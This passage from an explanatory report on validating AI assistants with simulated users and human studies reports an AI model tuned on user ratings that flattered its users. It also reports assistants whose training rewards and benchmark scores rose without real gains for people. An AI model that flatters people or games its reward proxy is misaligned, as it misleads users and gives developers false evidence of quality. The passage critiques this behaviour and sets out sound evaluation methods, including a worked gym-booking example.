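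A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good.

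Later research included people in the final stage of the experiment. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user. Some simulators were language models instructed to play a user, and another had learned from real users' messages. Everything else stayed the same, including the two language models that judged the conversations and set the reward.

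The assistant's rewards kept rising as it trained with a role-playing simulator. But when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained original only 50.6 per cent of the time (margin of error ±4.2 points). They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1 per cent of the time (±3.8 points). Role-playing users are predictable and cooperative, so the assistant had practised on conversations of a kind it rarely had with people. Unlike in the case of the false promises, the judges may have scored the practice conversations quite accurately. Using a larger model to play the user brought little or no improvement.

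Suh and colleagues also scored the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark whose results closely match human votes in comparisons of different language models ($r^2 = 0.94$). It ranked the assistants in the same order as people did but showed larger gains, with win rates over the original of 55.4 per cent for the first and 68.4 per cent for the second. The two tests used different tasks, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer who relied on the benchmark would have concluded that training with the role-playing simulator had worked, even though people couldn't tell the difference.

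Testing assistants with a simulator they didn't train with can provide a cheaper warning sign. The assistants that had trained with role-playing simulators also did much worse when Suh and colleagues tested them with the realistic one. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses a similar check and recommends judging a simulator both by how closely it resembles people and by how well agents trained with it cope with other users. Agents trained with its simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine user models that were new to both groups. However, those nine are also language models, so they may miss the same problems, which a person would expose.

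### A validation procedure

Suppose a company that makes a booking agent for gym members wants to claim that its new version does no harm. It should first write down a claim that could turn out to be false and say whose welfare the claim is about. For example, "Members who don't use the agent are at most 1 percentage point more likely to lose a place than under the old version" specifies the party, the outcome, the baseline and the largest increase the company would accept. "The new version is safe for members" is too vague. The company should state its claims about users and gym staff separately, because a proxy that works for one party may fail for another.

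The company then needs to choose whom to measure. Its own list of users leaves out everyone the claim is about, so it should sample from the gyms' membership lists and include enough older members and people who speak different dialects. It can randomly assign whole gyms to the old or the new version, for the same reason that researchers randomise whole towns. Interviewers can ask members whether they missed a class, and the company can check the answers against the gym's attendance records, which don't come from the agent.

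At the same time, the company runs its proxy on the same versions. Suppose it also claims that the agent gets users into the classes they want, and tests four versions with simulated users and with 300 people each:

| Version | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 66% |
| B | 78% | 68% |
| C | 73% | 60% |
| D | 61% | 45% |

The simulator overstates success rates by between 10 and 16 points, so a company that advertised a success rate of 82 per cent would mislead its customers. The simulator's rankings are more accurate. It puts five of the six possible pairs in the same order as people do and reverses only A and B.

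With 300 people per version, the difference between two success rates has a margin of error of about 8 points. D is clearly the worst, but the order of A and B could easily be chance, and testing whether a 2-point difference is real would take almost 9,000 people per version. This suggests that the simulator can identify a bad version, but nobody yet knows whether it can choose between two good ones. Project Deal's survey was also limited by its sample size, with 28 people to compare two models.

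Uncertainty matters even more for a claim of no harm, since a small study often finds no significant difference simply because it is small. Suppose 2.5 per cent of non-users lose a place under the old version and 3.0 per cent under the new one, in samples of 1,000 each. That is a rise of 0.5 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 1.9. The true range is wider because members of the same gym tend to have similar results. The company promised a rise of at most 1 point, which these data don't support. It can collect more data or withdraw the claim, but it shouldn't report that it found no harm.

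All of this applies only to the versions the company tested. After each retraining, the company should repeat the comparison with a fresh sample, even a small one, and check whether the change in the proxy predicted how people's outcomes changed. It should also repeat the check after updating the simulator or the model that judges the conversations, because either update changes the proxy. If developers use the human results to adjust the agent or the simulator, the next check needs new people.
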